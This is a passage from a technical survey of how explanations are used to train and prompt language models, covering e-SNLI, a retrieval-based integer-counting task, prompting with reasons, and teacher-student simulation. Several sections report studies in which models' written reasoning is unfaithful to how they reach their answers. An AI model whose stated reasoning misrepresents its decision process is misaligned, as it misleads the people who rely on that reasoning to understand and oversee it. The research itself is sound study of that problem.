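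In the nearest test in the appendices, Ludan and colleagues took the label-only models they had trained on e-SNLI with a planted cue and put ten examples without the correlation in the prompt. Examples with only answers raised average accuracy from 71.4% to 79.8%. Examples with an explanation before each answer raised it only to 74.4% and left predictions more correlated with the cue (0.307 against 0.225). So with the weights fixed, prompting a model to explain first worked less well than showing it more answers. But these models had learned to output a bare label, and may have written poor explanations for that reason.

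The appendices also show that text placed before the answer sometimes states the answer. Of five sample explanations from the CREAK model, one begins "This is true" and another begins "False". In these cases the model had chosen its answer before giving any reason, even though the format put the explanation first.

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* compared training with the explanation before the label and after it, using models of up to about 2 billion parameters and explanations written by a larger model. Shuffling the words within each training explanation made almost no difference when the explanation came after the label. When it came before, GPT-2's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 67.2% to 34.6%. The text written first therefore affects what comes after it. But some of the fall may come from outputs that never reached a usable answer, since Gemma-2B scored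 only 20.5% on a dataset with two options per question, where guessing would score about 50%.

Part of the effect of writing the explanation first might also come from the extra computation that additional tokens allow. In the same experiments, putting meaningless filler tokens before the label improved GPT-2's accuracy, but never as much as real explanations did.

### Answering without the written reasoning

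The most direct way to separate the two accounts is to train a model to reason before answering, then make it answer without reasoning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* with agents that carry out household tasks, science experiments and software function calls. The researchers trained the agents to write a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) before choosing an action. At several points in training, they also made the agents choose an action immediately by starting their reply with the marker that normally follows the reasoning.

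Actions chosen with and without written reasoning improved in parallel during training, and reasoning first kept a roughly constant advantage. Most of the improvement was therefore in the weights and did not need the written text. When Liu and colleagues replaced an agent's reasoning with reasoning that supported a different action, agents from later in training were more likely to keep the action they would have chosen without reasoning.

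They attribute this partly to their long prompts, which include the task history and receive nearly 80% of the model's attention when it chooses an action. In datasets with shorter prompts, the actions with and without reasoning did not converge much during training. Ludan and colleagues' inputs are only a sentence or two long, so their models may depend more on the explanation.

Small models can lose accuracy by relying on their own explanations. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) trained models on labels and machine-written explanations as separate outputs, so the same model could answer directly or explain first. Over five Chinese-language tasks, a model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 77.0% when it answered directly and 65.5% when it explained first. A model trained only on labels scored 73.4%. Training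 on explanations therefore improved direct answers, but writing an explanation at test time more than cancelled the gain. Ludan and colleagues' smallest models showed similar losses.

None of these experiments planted a cue in the training data, so they show where accuracy gains come from but not what makes a model rely less on a cue. Applying the same test to a model trained with a planted cue would settle the question. If the cue regained its influence when the model skipped the explanation, then writing the explanation had been reducing the model's reliance on it; otherwise, the reduction came from changes to the weights during training.

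### Editing the written reasoning

Researchers can also change the reasoning rather than remove it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes the standard versions of this test: inserting mistakes, paraphrasing the reasoning, or replacing it with filler. If an inserted mistake changes the answer and a paraphrase doesn't, the answer depends on the content of the reasoning.

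Agreement between reasoning and answer is weaker evidence. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), training on rationales followed by answers raised this agreement by about 9 points. But if a model derives both its reasoning and its answer from the same input feature, they will agree even if neither affects the other.

Models' answers depend heavily on the reasoning they write first when a task is a chain of steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave models a list of facts about invented words and asked questions that required two to six lookups in a row. When they replaced one intermediate result with another that led to a known different answer, Qwen3-4B gave that answer in 88.2% of cases.

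They also used activation patching, leaving the text unchanged and copying activations from a run where the model had written the other result. This changed the answer as predicted in 76.9% of cases. Editing the text may overstate how much the model normally depends on its reasoning, because the model can respond to a visible inconsistency. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its written steps, and the share of cases where patching changed the answer as predicted fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six.

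Models depend less on what they write before the answer when they can get the answer directly from the input. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write a structured intermediate result, such as a marking rubric or a trace of a program's variables, that fully determined the correct output. In a fact-checking task, the models' answers matched their own checklists 72% of the time on average before any edit to the checklist, but only 49% of the time both before and after an edit. The gap between these two rates was about 18 to 23 points on three of the four benchmarks.

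For program traces, the gap was largest in the most capable model, Qwen3-235B. Its answers matched its own trace in 74% of cases, but matched the trace both before and after an edit in only 16%. It could apparently run the short programs without the trace, and ignored the edit. When Somov and colleagues had models pass the structure to a tool that computed the result, most of the gap disappeared in most models. They conclude that much of the gap came from the difficulty of the calculation. But a model that calls the tool only has to copy the edited structure, which is easier than basing its own answer on it.

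Sentiment classification is closer to Ludan and colleagues' tasks, since the model can often get the answer directly from a short text. On this task, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) classed only about 14% of DeepSeek-V3.2's written steps as necessary to the answer. Asking the model to explain why each step was needed raised this only to 15.4%. In question answering, by contrast, *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) found that swapping an entity in the rationale changed the final label in 34% of cases, and making the rationale contradict the answer changed it in 45%. Harmless paraphrases left the label stable.

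Models trained specifically to reason also produce unfaithful reasoning. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserted plausible but flawed reasoning into the output of 12 open models on 7,186 problems, and classed 49.7% of the outputs as unfaithful. Most failures were inconsistencies, such as reasoning towards one answer and then giving another without explaining the change. However, the measure also counts a model as unfaithful if it spots the inserted error and returns to its original conclusion, which is usually what a user would want.

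Training can make answers depend more on the written reasoning, but only if it directly rewards that dependence. Somov and colleagues trained two models to prefer answers that followed an edited structure over answers that ignored it. On the marking task, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that matched the structure both before and after an edit rose from 52% to 73%. On fact-checking, the same training raised the model's accuracy from 63% to 92%, but the share of answers that matched the structure both times went from 31% to 29%.

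## Past explanations retrieved as inputs: the integer-counting task

Hase and Bansal gave a model existing explanations of other examples as input, rather than having it write its own explanation before answering. They thought inputs were the most promising of the three uses, partly because using explanations as training targets had not raised accuracy and conditioning a model on explanations it had written had brought no sustained gain. Text explanations are also well suited to use as inputs, because pretrained language models can learn facts and task descriptions from their input without any change to their weights.

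### Missing explanations and leaked labels

Usually nobody has written an explanation for a new example, so the model has none to take as input. An interactive system can ask its user for one, since the user is already paying attention, but a system meant to run unattended can't.

Collecting explanations for the test set does not solve the problem, because the wording of an explanation can be enough to reveal the label, which is called label leakage. In e-SNLI, the explanation for the hypothesis "A blonde baby" is "Not all babies are blonde", and for "A girl has blonde hair" it is "Not all girls have blonde hair." Both pairs are labeled neutral, and the words "not all" suggest that label whatever the premise.

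Leakage can also cause problems during training. A model that reads each training example's own explanation can learn to pick the label out of it, which doesn't work when those explanations are unavailable at test time. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2020) retrieved training explanations at test time but let the model see an example's own explanation during training. To avoid this mismatch, Hase and Bansal had their model retrieve only the explanations of other training examples, during both training and testing.

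### Summing predictions over retrieved explanations

The model has two parts, a retriever with parameters η and a classifier with parameters θ. Together they compute

p(y|x) = Σ p_θ(y|x,e) · p_η(e|x),

where the sum runs over the k explanations that the retriever ranks highest for the input x. The retriever turns the input and each explanation into vectors, f(x) and f(e), and weights each explanation in proportion to exp(f(e)·f(x)). The classifier makes one prediction per explanation, and the weights average the predictions.

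Suppose the retriever gives two explanations weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the classifier assigns the correct label a probability of 0.95 after reading the first and 0.5 after reading the second. The combined probability is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would raise it to 0.905. Training on the labels therefore leads the retriever to give more weight to explanations that help the classifier, without anyone having to mark which ones help.

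Each term of the sum can include several explanations. In the main version, Hase and Bansal joined the input and six explanations into one text and summed over six such texts, so each prediction used 36 explanations. The classifier was RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model, and the retriever was a RoBERTa model trained further to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.

### Counting 80s and 40s

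In the counting task, the label depends on information that is in the explanation but not in the input. Each input is a list of 20 integers. One list begins with the index 962 and the indicator 1, and its other 18 numbers include two 80s, one 40, seven 17s and two 27s. The explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). It means that for lists with index 962, we compare the number of 80s and 40s if the indicator is 1, and the number of 17s and 27s if the indicator is 2. The label is 1 if the first number in the pair appears more often than the second. This list has more 80s than 40s, so its label is 1.

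The other pair would have given the same label, since there are more 17s than 27s. Across the dataset, the two pairs give the same label in half of the examples.

The standard training set has 5,000 lists and 500 index values, so ten lists share each explanation. A model may therefore receive the exact explanation for its current list, retrieved from another list with the same index. This does not leak the label, because the explanation gives the numbers to count but not the result.

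A model without explanations could still learn which numbers go with which index, but it has only about five lists from which to learn each pair. Its accuracy was about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on ten times as many lists, still without explanations, raised accuracy to 87.11%. With the original 5,000 lists and retrieved explanations, accuracy was above 98%, as high as with an ideal retriever that always returns explanations with the right index. Leaving the retriever untrained lowered accuracy by about 7 points.

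Retrieval helped this much only because the task was hard to infer. When Hase and Bansal cut the number of index values to a handful, so that each had hundreds or thousands of lists, the model did as well without explanations as when it received the right numbers directly.

The index also links each list to its explanation. Removing it from the inputs cut accuracy from 98.6% to 54.7%, since the retriever had almost nothing left to match. In a harder version, every training list had its own index and the test lists had new ones, so no retrieved explanation was exactly right. There, retrieval raised accuracy by 7.6 points over the model without explanations when similar indices corresponded to similar numbers, and by 4.3 points when they did not.

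When each explanation contained only half the numbers, the model could combine two and still reach 98% accuracy with ideal retrieval, though accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower with the trained retriever. Random errors of up to 2 in each number limited accuracy to about 92%, even with ideal retrieval.

### Naming the causal numbers

One version of the task tests whether an explanation can keep a model from relying on a shortcut. The pair that the indicator selects is the causal feature, and the other pair is a potential shortcut. Hase and Bansal trained models on lists where the two pairs agreed either always or half the time, and tested them on lists where the pairs agreed half the time. An ideal retriever supplied either the full explanation or just the two causal numbers (80 and 40 for the list above).

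| Explanation | Pairs agree half the time in training | Pairs always agree in training |
|---|---|---|
| All four numbers | above 99% | about 75% |
| Only the two causal numbers | about 75% | about 75% |

Hase and Bansal think the models that failed most likely answered 1 whenever the first number was the more common in either pair. On the half of the test lists where the pairs agree, this rule is always right. On the other half, one pair points to 1 and the other to 0, so the rule always answers 1, and the label is 1 in half of those cases. Its accuracy is

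½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

However, a model could also score 75% without using this rule. A model that ignored the indicator and always compared the first pair would be right whenever the pairs agree and half the time when they disagree. In general, a model should score 75% if it can compare both pairs but cannot tell which one matters.

As in the two-feature classifier, when the pairs always agree, the indicator never affects the label, so the model has no reason to use it. The full explanation still made the model more accurate than one without explanations, because it helped the model find the relevant numbers, though not choose between them.

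The failure of the two causal numbers when the pairs agreed only half the time is harder to explain. A model that ignored the explanation's meaning would get about a quarter of its training labels wrong, so training strongly favored learning that meaning. A person would find "80 and 40" a simpler instruction than four numbers and an indicator, but the model receives it as two more integers at the end of a list, with only a separator to set them apart. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model will interpret an explanation as its author does. The either-feature rule also explains this case less naturally, because the model would have to pick out the other pair from the list without help from the explanation.

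Two further results are more encouraging. Full explanations worked at every correlation except a perfect one, so the training data need only some examples in which the features disagree. And when Hase and Bansal added 5 to every number in the full explanations, the model did poorly with a small training set but learned to decode the numbers when the set was larger. More data might also make the two-number explanations work.

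### No gain on three existing datasets

Hase and Bansal then tried retrieval on e-SNLI and on two relation-extraction datasets, SemEval and TACRED, in which a model decides how two marked items in a sentence are related. The table shows accuracy with the full training sets and 95% intervals for the change.

| Dataset | Training examples | Explanations | No explanations | With retrieval | Change |
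|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 549,367 | 91.06 | 91.41 | +0.35 ± 0.79 |
| SemEval | 7,016 | 203 | 76.94 | 76.91 | −0.03 ± 2.24 |
| TACRED | 68,124 | 169 | 88.29 | 88.59 | +0.30 ± 0.71 |

Explanations gave no significant gain with smaller training sets either. But increasing the number of TACRED examples from 5,000 to 10,000, without explanations, raised accuracy by 1.28 points.

SemEval and TACRED are weak tests of the idea. TACRED has about four explanations per relation type, and each describes a narrow pattern, such as the phrase "is married to" between two names. e-SNLI has plenty of explanations, but a pretrained model has probably already learned the facts they supply, such as that not all babies are blonde. All three tests also used ordinary test sets, which might not reveal a change in what the model relies on.

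From the counting task, Hase and Bansal drew up six preconditions and suggested that each of these datasets fails at least one:

1. The explanation helps the model infer something relevant that it could not infer as well from the input alone.
2. An easily computed feature, like the index, links new inputs to explanations.
3. Explanations of some examples are relevant to others.
4. The classifier knows how to interpret the explanations, or can learn to from the data.
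5. The classifier is reasonably good before the retriever starts training.
6. The retriever is reasonably good before the classifier starts training.

The last two come from training runs that collapsed. Training failed when both parts were trained together from the start. It also failed when the retriever started without the extra training on sentence meaning, which worked no better than starting with random weights.

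The experiments do not show which precondition fails on which dataset. Hase and Bansal expected that language models would need explanations less as they stored more knowledge, but could benefit more from them as they got better at interpreting text. They also predicted that models would learn this interpretation skill during pretraining.

### Explanations in prompts

Prompting a language model with a few explained examples tests this prediction more directly. The experimenter chooses the examples, so no retriever has to be trained, and the model's weights stay fixed. The result then depends mainly on whether the explanation adds anything and whether the model can interpret it.

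*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* is one source for an early positive result.

According to that 2024 paper, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found that placing explanations after the answers in a prompt's examples improved performance more than instructions or other controls did. With that order, the model answers the new question before writing any explanation of its own, so the benefit must come from the explanations it reads.

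The GPT-3 experiments by Si and colleagues most resemble the causal-number test, because two features predicted the label equally well in every example in the prompt. In the instruction-trained version, adding reasons that cited the less conventional feature had a large effect on average, but the effect varied widely between features. The table shows the share of answers that matched the cited feature's label on texts where the two features predicted different labels. The last four rows are from natural language inference.

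| Feature cited in the reasons | No reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all features and datasets | 30.5% | 64.3% |
| Genre (government or fiction) | 28.7% | 76.4% |
| Length of the hypothesis | 27.3% | 53.8% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 34.7% | 43.8% |
| Word overlap | 39.2% | 42.3% |

For genre, this model used an explanation to choose between perfectly correlated features, which RoBERTa could not do in the counting task. It must have learned how to interpret such reasons before it saw the prompt. On average, replacing half of the examples with ones in which the features disagreed added 21.1 points, and including reasons had a larger effect. But each reason stood between the text and its label, so a model that continued the pattern would write a reason before answering. Some of the effect may come from that.

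Avoiding shortcuts usually requires steering a model the other way, from a surface feature towards the conventional one, such as entailment. Reasons helped less in that direction, adding 6.9 points to the instruction-trained version's 59.1%.

He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, used prompts with eight examples to test explanations on datasets designed to make shortcuts fail, including HANS. On ordinary SNLI pairs, human explanations raised the accuracy of all five models tested. Across twelve test sets, ten of them adversarial, human explanations raised average accuracy for Mistral 7B (from 50.3% to 53.5%) and GPT-3.5-turbo (from 62.4% to 66.2%) but lowered it by 0.5 to 2.6 points for the other three models. On HANS, four of the five models did worse with human explanations than without them.

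Explanations written by ChatGPT worked better, provided it had a few human ones to imitate. They raised every model's average, by 3.3 to 7.3 points, and every model's accuracy on HANS. Without human explanations to imitate, ChatGPT wrote explanations that lowered the average for four of the five models. He and colleagues also tried choosing examples that resembled the test input, without explanations. This helped on ordinary test sets, but on adversarial ones it scored more than 8 points lower than the ChatGPT explanations. Similarity to the input may be a poor guide to relevance when the test data are designed to look misleadingly familiar.

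The effects are similar but smaller with a stronger model. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) found that machine-written explanations raised GPT-4o's accuracy on six of eight adversarial sets, by 2.3 to 4.9 points. Accuracy fell slightly on HANS (from 88.1% to 86.4%) and PAWS (from 65.2% to 63.8%), both within the variation between runs. Both datasets target word overlap, and reasons barely changed GPT-3's reliance on that feature. Giving a reason for every possible label, not just the correct one, raised GPT-4o's accuracy above the plain prompt's on all eight sets, but lowered it by 4.8 points on ordinary paraphrase questions. In all these prompts the model also reasons before it answers, so the scores do not separate the benefit of reading explanations from that of writing them.

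The most recent comparison, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026), tests human explanations but measures only ordinary accuracy. It gave four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, six examples that the model had previously got wrong. Adding human explanations changed average accuracy from 72.4% to 72.6% on e-SNLI and from 79.1% to 77.3% on ECQA, a version of CommonsenseQA with human explanations. The e-SNLI result matches the earlier null result from RoBERTa, which is several model generations older.

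The models do seem to take in what the explanations mean. When Dhaini and colleagues swapped the human explanations between examples, accuracy fell by 10.6 points on e-SNLI, but not on ECQA. But correct explanations add almost nothing to accuracy on e-SNLI. This suggests that the models meet the interpretation condition there but fail the first condition, because the explanations contain little that the models could not work out themselves.

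Machine-written explanations brought large gains on other tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions, where accuracy rose from 67.1% to about 90%. But asking for step-by-step reasoning, with no examples, gave 80.6% on that task. Much of the gain may therefore come from the reasoning that the explanations encourage. All the prompting results here come from models from early 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may interpret explanations better while needing them less.

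### Warnings and instructions about features

If a model can interpret a reason, a general warning about shortcuts might be enough. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested this on questions about images in which some feature suggests a wrong answer, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. They told models that an image might contain misleading features and asked them to describe those features, then answer without relying on them. GPT-4o's accuracy on the hardest set rose from 16% to 42%, but guessing gives 41%.

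That rise overstates the effect, because the set consists of questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong, and almost any change of prompt would recover some of them. Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B started at 35% and 38% and gained about 14 points each. Training the model worked better than warning it. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on synthetic images with some of these shortcuts raised its accuracy on other kinds of shortcut from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by about 14 points.

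Training can also teach a model to follow instructions about particular features. *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (Lamb, Davies and colleagues, 2024) pairs each training input with an instruction to focus on or ignore a feature, and the correct output depends on the instruction. For a sentence pair from a government document, the target is the true inference label if the instruction is to ignore genre, and a label assigned to government documents if it is to focus on genre. Genre and the true label are unrelated in the main training set, so the model cannot fit the targets without using the instruction. That incentive was missing when the pairs of integers always agreed.

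After this training, models with 7 to 13 billion parameters followed the instructions on held-out data. When instructed to ignore genre, they kept accuracy above 80% on genres absent from the training data. On questions designed to elicit social stereotypes, they also followed instructions about types of bias not included in training.

The same models did much worse when given only a prompt containing the instruction and four examples. Lamb and colleagues conclude that the models did not change their behaviour when the instruction changed. But four examples can hardly show which label goes with each of three genres, so when the instruction was to focus on genre, some of the failure may be due to missing information rather than an inability to interpret the instruction.

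Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, object that prompts can change a model's outputs without changing the computation behind them. Their method lets the instruction adjust the weights directly. For each weight matrix W, the model uses

W′ = W + Σ g_j(I) · ΔW_j,

where each ΔW_j is a small trained update meant for one kind of evidence, such as background or sound, and the gate g_j(I), between 0 and 1, depends only on the instruction I. The gates are a learned interpretation function in Hase and Bansal's sense, since they turn text into a change of parameters. As in the work of Lamb and colleagues, some training targets follow the shortcut when the instruction calls for it. Both methods thus leave the model able to use the shortcut, and make its reliance depend on what the instruction asks for.

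## The same explanations in different uses: teacher and student models

The experiments so far differ in their explanations, tasks and models, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of how the explanations are used. A few studies come closer by using the same explanations in more than one way. Most of these studies train a student model to predict the outputs of a teacher, which can be a person or another model.

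### Explanations that disappear at test time

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, measured explanations by how much they help a student learn to predict its teacher. The paper appeared in a journal in 2022, and later studies have reused its design. The student trains on inputs x, the teacher's outputs f_T(x) and the teacher's explanations. It then has to predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs without any explanations. Its score is the simulation accuracy,

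A(f_S, f_T) = E[1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)}],

which is the share of new inputs on which student and teacher agree. The value of the explanations is the difference between this score and the score of a student trained on the teacher's outputs alone.

Pruthi and colleagues withhold explanations at test time, so explanations can raise the student's score only by changing its weights during training. This prevents label leakage, in which an explanation gives away the answer. Both highlighted words and written reasons can leak the label. If a teacher highlights the first tenth of a film review when its verdict is positive and the next tenth when it is negative, a student that sees the highlights can predict every verdict without reading the review. The choice of which words to highlight can therefore reveal the label, although *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* shows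 highlights to its student at test time on the grounds that they add no information to the input.

They used the same marked words in two ways. As a target, the student learns to mark the words itself while also learning to predict the label, with the loss

L = −Σ [log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,θ) + log p(eᵢ|xᵢ,φ,θ)].

Here yᵢ is the teacher's output, eᵢ is the set of marks, θ holds the parameters that the two tasks share, and φ belongs only to the part that marks words. As a prior, the marks enter through a penalty on the student's attention, the weights with which it combines information from different words. The penalty is

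λ · KL(α_exp ‖ α_student),

where α_student is the student's attention over the words and α_exp is spread evenly over the marked words and close to zero elsewhere.

### Human marks as a target and as a prior

In their experiments with people as teachers, Pruthi and colleagues used a set of questions about passages and the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had collected. In the question data, annotators had marked phrases in the question and the passage that refer to the same thing. The student was BERT-base, a pretrained language model. The table shows accuracy for the reviews and F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, for the questions.

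| Task | Training examples | No explanations | Marks as target | Marks as prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 600 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 81.5 |
| Film reviews | 900 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| Film reviews | 1,200 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| Questions | 500 | 28.9 | 29.7 | 31.2 |
| Questions | 1,500 | 43.7 | 42.7 | 47.2 |
| Questions | 2,500 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 52.6 |

The prior did best in every row. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the training target needs more data because the student first has to learn the marking task. With 600 marked reviews, the student trained with the prior did about as well as one trained on 1,200 reviews without marks. Since highlighting roughly doubled the time that most of Zaidan's annotators spent on a review, the marks may have saved about as much annotation time as they took.

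On the question data, the gain also depends on how the explanation is turned into a penalty. The annotations pair each phrase in the question with a phrase in the passage, but the prior in the table does not use the pairing. A penalty that instead rewards attention from each question phrase to its partner in the passage raised F1 to 37.3, 49.6 and 54.0 at the three training sizes. With 500 examples, the gain was 8.4 points, compared with 2.3 when the same annotations were used in a simple attention penalty and 0.8 when they were used as a target.

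### Marks produced by a model

Pruthi and colleagues also used a BERT-base model as the teacher. It classified film reviews with 93.5% accuracy, and seven attribution methods each marked the 10% of words they scored as most important to its output. The methods often disagreed. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the teacher's outputs on altered versions of a text, shared only 15% of its marked words with the teacher's attention, compared with the 10% expected from random marking.

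The main experiments used more training examples when explanations were a target than when they were a prior, so the gains from the two uses aren't directly comparable. But in one set of runs, BERT-base students trained on 2,000 examples in both cases. Without explanations, their simulation accuracy was 92.6%.

| Source of the marks | As target | As prior |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 94.4 | 95.2 |
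| Integrated Gradients | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| Layer conductance | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Gradient norm | 93.1 | 92.4 |
| Gradient × input | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 92.6 |

The most useful marks helped more as a prior than as a target, while both kinds of simple gradient did slightly better as targets. Most of these differences are under a point. Attention came first in both uses, although it might have an advantage as a prior because the penalty acts on attention.

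The methods ranked similarly, but not identically, when their explanations were used as priors and as targets. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.64 over three kinds of student model. It ranged from 0.35 for BERT-base to 0.89 for a smaller recurrent network with attention. For BERT-base, marks from DeepLIFT had an average rank of 4 out of 10 as a prior but 9.5 as a target.

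The trick of marking the first or second tenth of the review helps test the design. As a prior, these marks cut BERT-base's simulation accuracy from 91.5% to 82.8% with 1,000 examples, presumably because they drew attention away from the words that mattered. As a target, they made little difference to BERT-base but raised the accuracy of a recurrent network without attention from 71.1% to 77.4% with 4,000 examples, almost as much as the best marks did. Predicting such marks amounts to predicting the label a second time, so the design prevents leakage at test time but doesn't guarantee that a gain comes from useful reasons. With 8,000 examples, the trick marks added only 0.6 points, while attention marks added 3.2.

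How useful a set of marks is also depends on the student. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, again used attention penalties and film reviews, but with a different pretrained model. Marks from Integrated Gradients, among the most useful in the earlier work, lowered simulation accuracy from 83.4% to 81.8% with 1,000 examples. Fernandes and colleagues then trained the explanations themselves, adjusting how much each part of the teacher's attention contributed so that students would learn more from them. This raised accuracy to 92.6%.

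### Reading an explanation and learning to produce it

Two studies already discussed also compared uses directly. In one, Lampinen and colleagues gave simulated agents the same explanations as training targets or as inputs. In a two-dimensional environment, learning to predict the explanations raised the agents' success at picking the odd object out from about 62% to 91%, but receiving them as inputs did not help. Agents that did both learned less than those that only predicted the explanations, perhaps because they could copy the explanation from input to output without learning the task. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the input condition, because some explanations arrived only after the agent had chosen an object. It also measured success at the task, not which feature the agents followed.

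*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* compares small models trained to write an explanation before the label with models trained to write it after. A model's own explanation is an input to its answer only when the explanation comes first. Averaged over three models and three datasets, accuracy was 64.9% without explanations, 69.9% with the explanation first and 73.2% with the label first. Using the explanation as both an input and a target therefore gave lower accuracy than using it only as a target.

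*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared reading with training more systematically. The teachers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered questions about passages from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset that includes unanswerable questions. There were 1,204 pairs of questions, each with an original question and a follow-up about the same passage. The explanation concerned the teacher's answer to the original question, and the aim was to predict the teacher's answer to the follow-up.

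The study tested six kinds of explanation. Four came from an attribution method that alters parts of the passage and measures the effect on the teacher's answer. Three of these used fixed templates to report the most important sentence, the most important word, or both, and for the fourth a language model rewrote the same evidence more fluently. The remaining two kinds were the teacher's own reasons, written either after its answer (post-hoc) or before it (chain of thought).

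In the reading condition, a judge model, GPT-5-mini, predicted the teacher's follow-up answer with and without the explanation in its prompt. In the training condition, a student with 3 billion parameters learned to reproduce the teacher's answers and explanations, then answered the follow-ups without seeing the teacher's explanations. Hong and Roth compared this student with one that wrote output in the same format but received no training signal on the explanation. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the rate of exact matches with the teacher's answer.

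| Explanation | Llama, judge | Llama, student | Mistral, judge | Mistral, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence template | +16.9 | −1.0 | +9.9 | 0.0 |
| Sentence and word template | +8.9 | −1.0 | +8.1 | +0.1 |
| Word template | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Rewritten attribution | +1.7 | −0.7 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| Post-hoc reason | +3.2 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +4.3 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +15.3 | +18.4 | +3.3 |

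The sentence template was the second most useful kind of explanation for the judge but gave the students little or no benefit. With Qwen as the teacher, it added 14.7 points for the judge and 0.2 for the student. Chain of thought was the only kind that helped the students of all three teachers.

For each kind of explanation, Hong and Roth also correlated the judge's gains with the students' gains across the three teachers and two measures of accuracy. Agreement was strongest for chain of thought and weaker or negative for the templates. The rank correlation calculated from their scores is about −0.31 for the sentence template. These figures are very uncertain because each correlation uses only six values and the two measures score the same answers. It is more informative to rank the six kinds of explanation by the judge's gains and by the student's gains. The two rankings have a correlation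 of only 0.09 for Llama and 0.39 for Mistral.

### Why a reader can gain when a learner does not

One likely reason for the gap is that the judge's prompt leaves out the passage. When the template quotes a sentence, the judge sees text it otherwise wouldn't, which may bear on the follow-up question. The student already has the whole passage. Two other results fit this explanation: even a randomly chosen sentence added about 4.5 points for the judge with Llama, and quoting the top three sentences instead of one raised the average gain across the three teachers from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

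Chain of thought also seems to help the judge mainly by conveying information about the passage and the question, rather than about how a particular model reached its answers. When Hong and Roth gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers, the gain was at least 79% of the gain from the target model's own reasoning.

A quoted sentence is also an easy training target. Once the student has an answer, it can often find the right sentence by searching the passage for that answer, so learning to quote teaches it little about how the teacher chooses answers. Chain-of-thought reasons sometimes contain more general reasoning. In one case, the teacher noted that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not the Office of Eastern Medicine in the question. A student could apply the same check to other unanswerable questions.

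The comparison changes the model as well as the use of the explanation, since the judge is much stronger than the student. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge instead, the sentence template added only 3.9 points for Llama, while chain of thought still added 17.9. Hong and Roth also didn't try attributions as a prior, the use that worked best for Pruthi and colleagues. Their results are therefore evidence only against using attributions as text to imitate.

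### Predicting a teacher without relying on the same features

Like ordinary accuracy, simulation accuracy doesn't show which features a model relies on. In the two-feature example, a student with weights (0, 1) would agree perfectly with a teacher with weights (1, 0) on the training inputs. Pruthi and colleagues tested their students on ordinary reviews and questions, which wouldn't reveal a shared shortcut. Hong and Roth used follow-up questions that ask for different information but don't change one feature while holding the rest fixed.

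The attention penalty also does not ensure that a student relies on the marked words. In BERT, it applies to the last layer, where each word's representation already includes information from the other words, so attention to a marked word can carry information from an unmarked one.

The attribution results also show that explanations can score well on faithfulness to the teacher without helping a student. LIME came first on two standard proxies for faithfulness, which measure how the teacher's output changes when it is given only the marked words or everything except them. LIME's marks did not help the BERT-base student with 2,000 examples. Pruthi and colleagues point out that LIME has an advantage on these proxies because it is fitted to altered texts. Fernandes and colleagues warn against judging explanations by simulation accuracy alone.

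Testing the student on shifted data gives better evidence. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) did this in *Good Teachers Explain*, using image classifiers and a teacher that had learned to ignore the background. The students trained on pictures whose background was highly correlated with the class, and the test reversed that correlation. Students trained to match the teacher's attributions as well as its outputs were significantly more accurate on this test than students trained to match only its outputs, and they agreed with the teacher more often.

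## Attribution penalties compared with masked training images

If a person outlines the object in a photograph, a developer can penalise the model for attribution outside the outline, or use the outline to edit the photograph, for instance by blanking out the background, and train on the edited copy. The penalty is the classical form of explanation-guided learning, and its early results were strong.

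### The case for a penalty

Ross and colleagues argued that if an attribution faithfully describes a model's behaviour, constraining the attribution to match what people know should bring the behaviour closer to it too. Their loss is

L = −Σ y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²,

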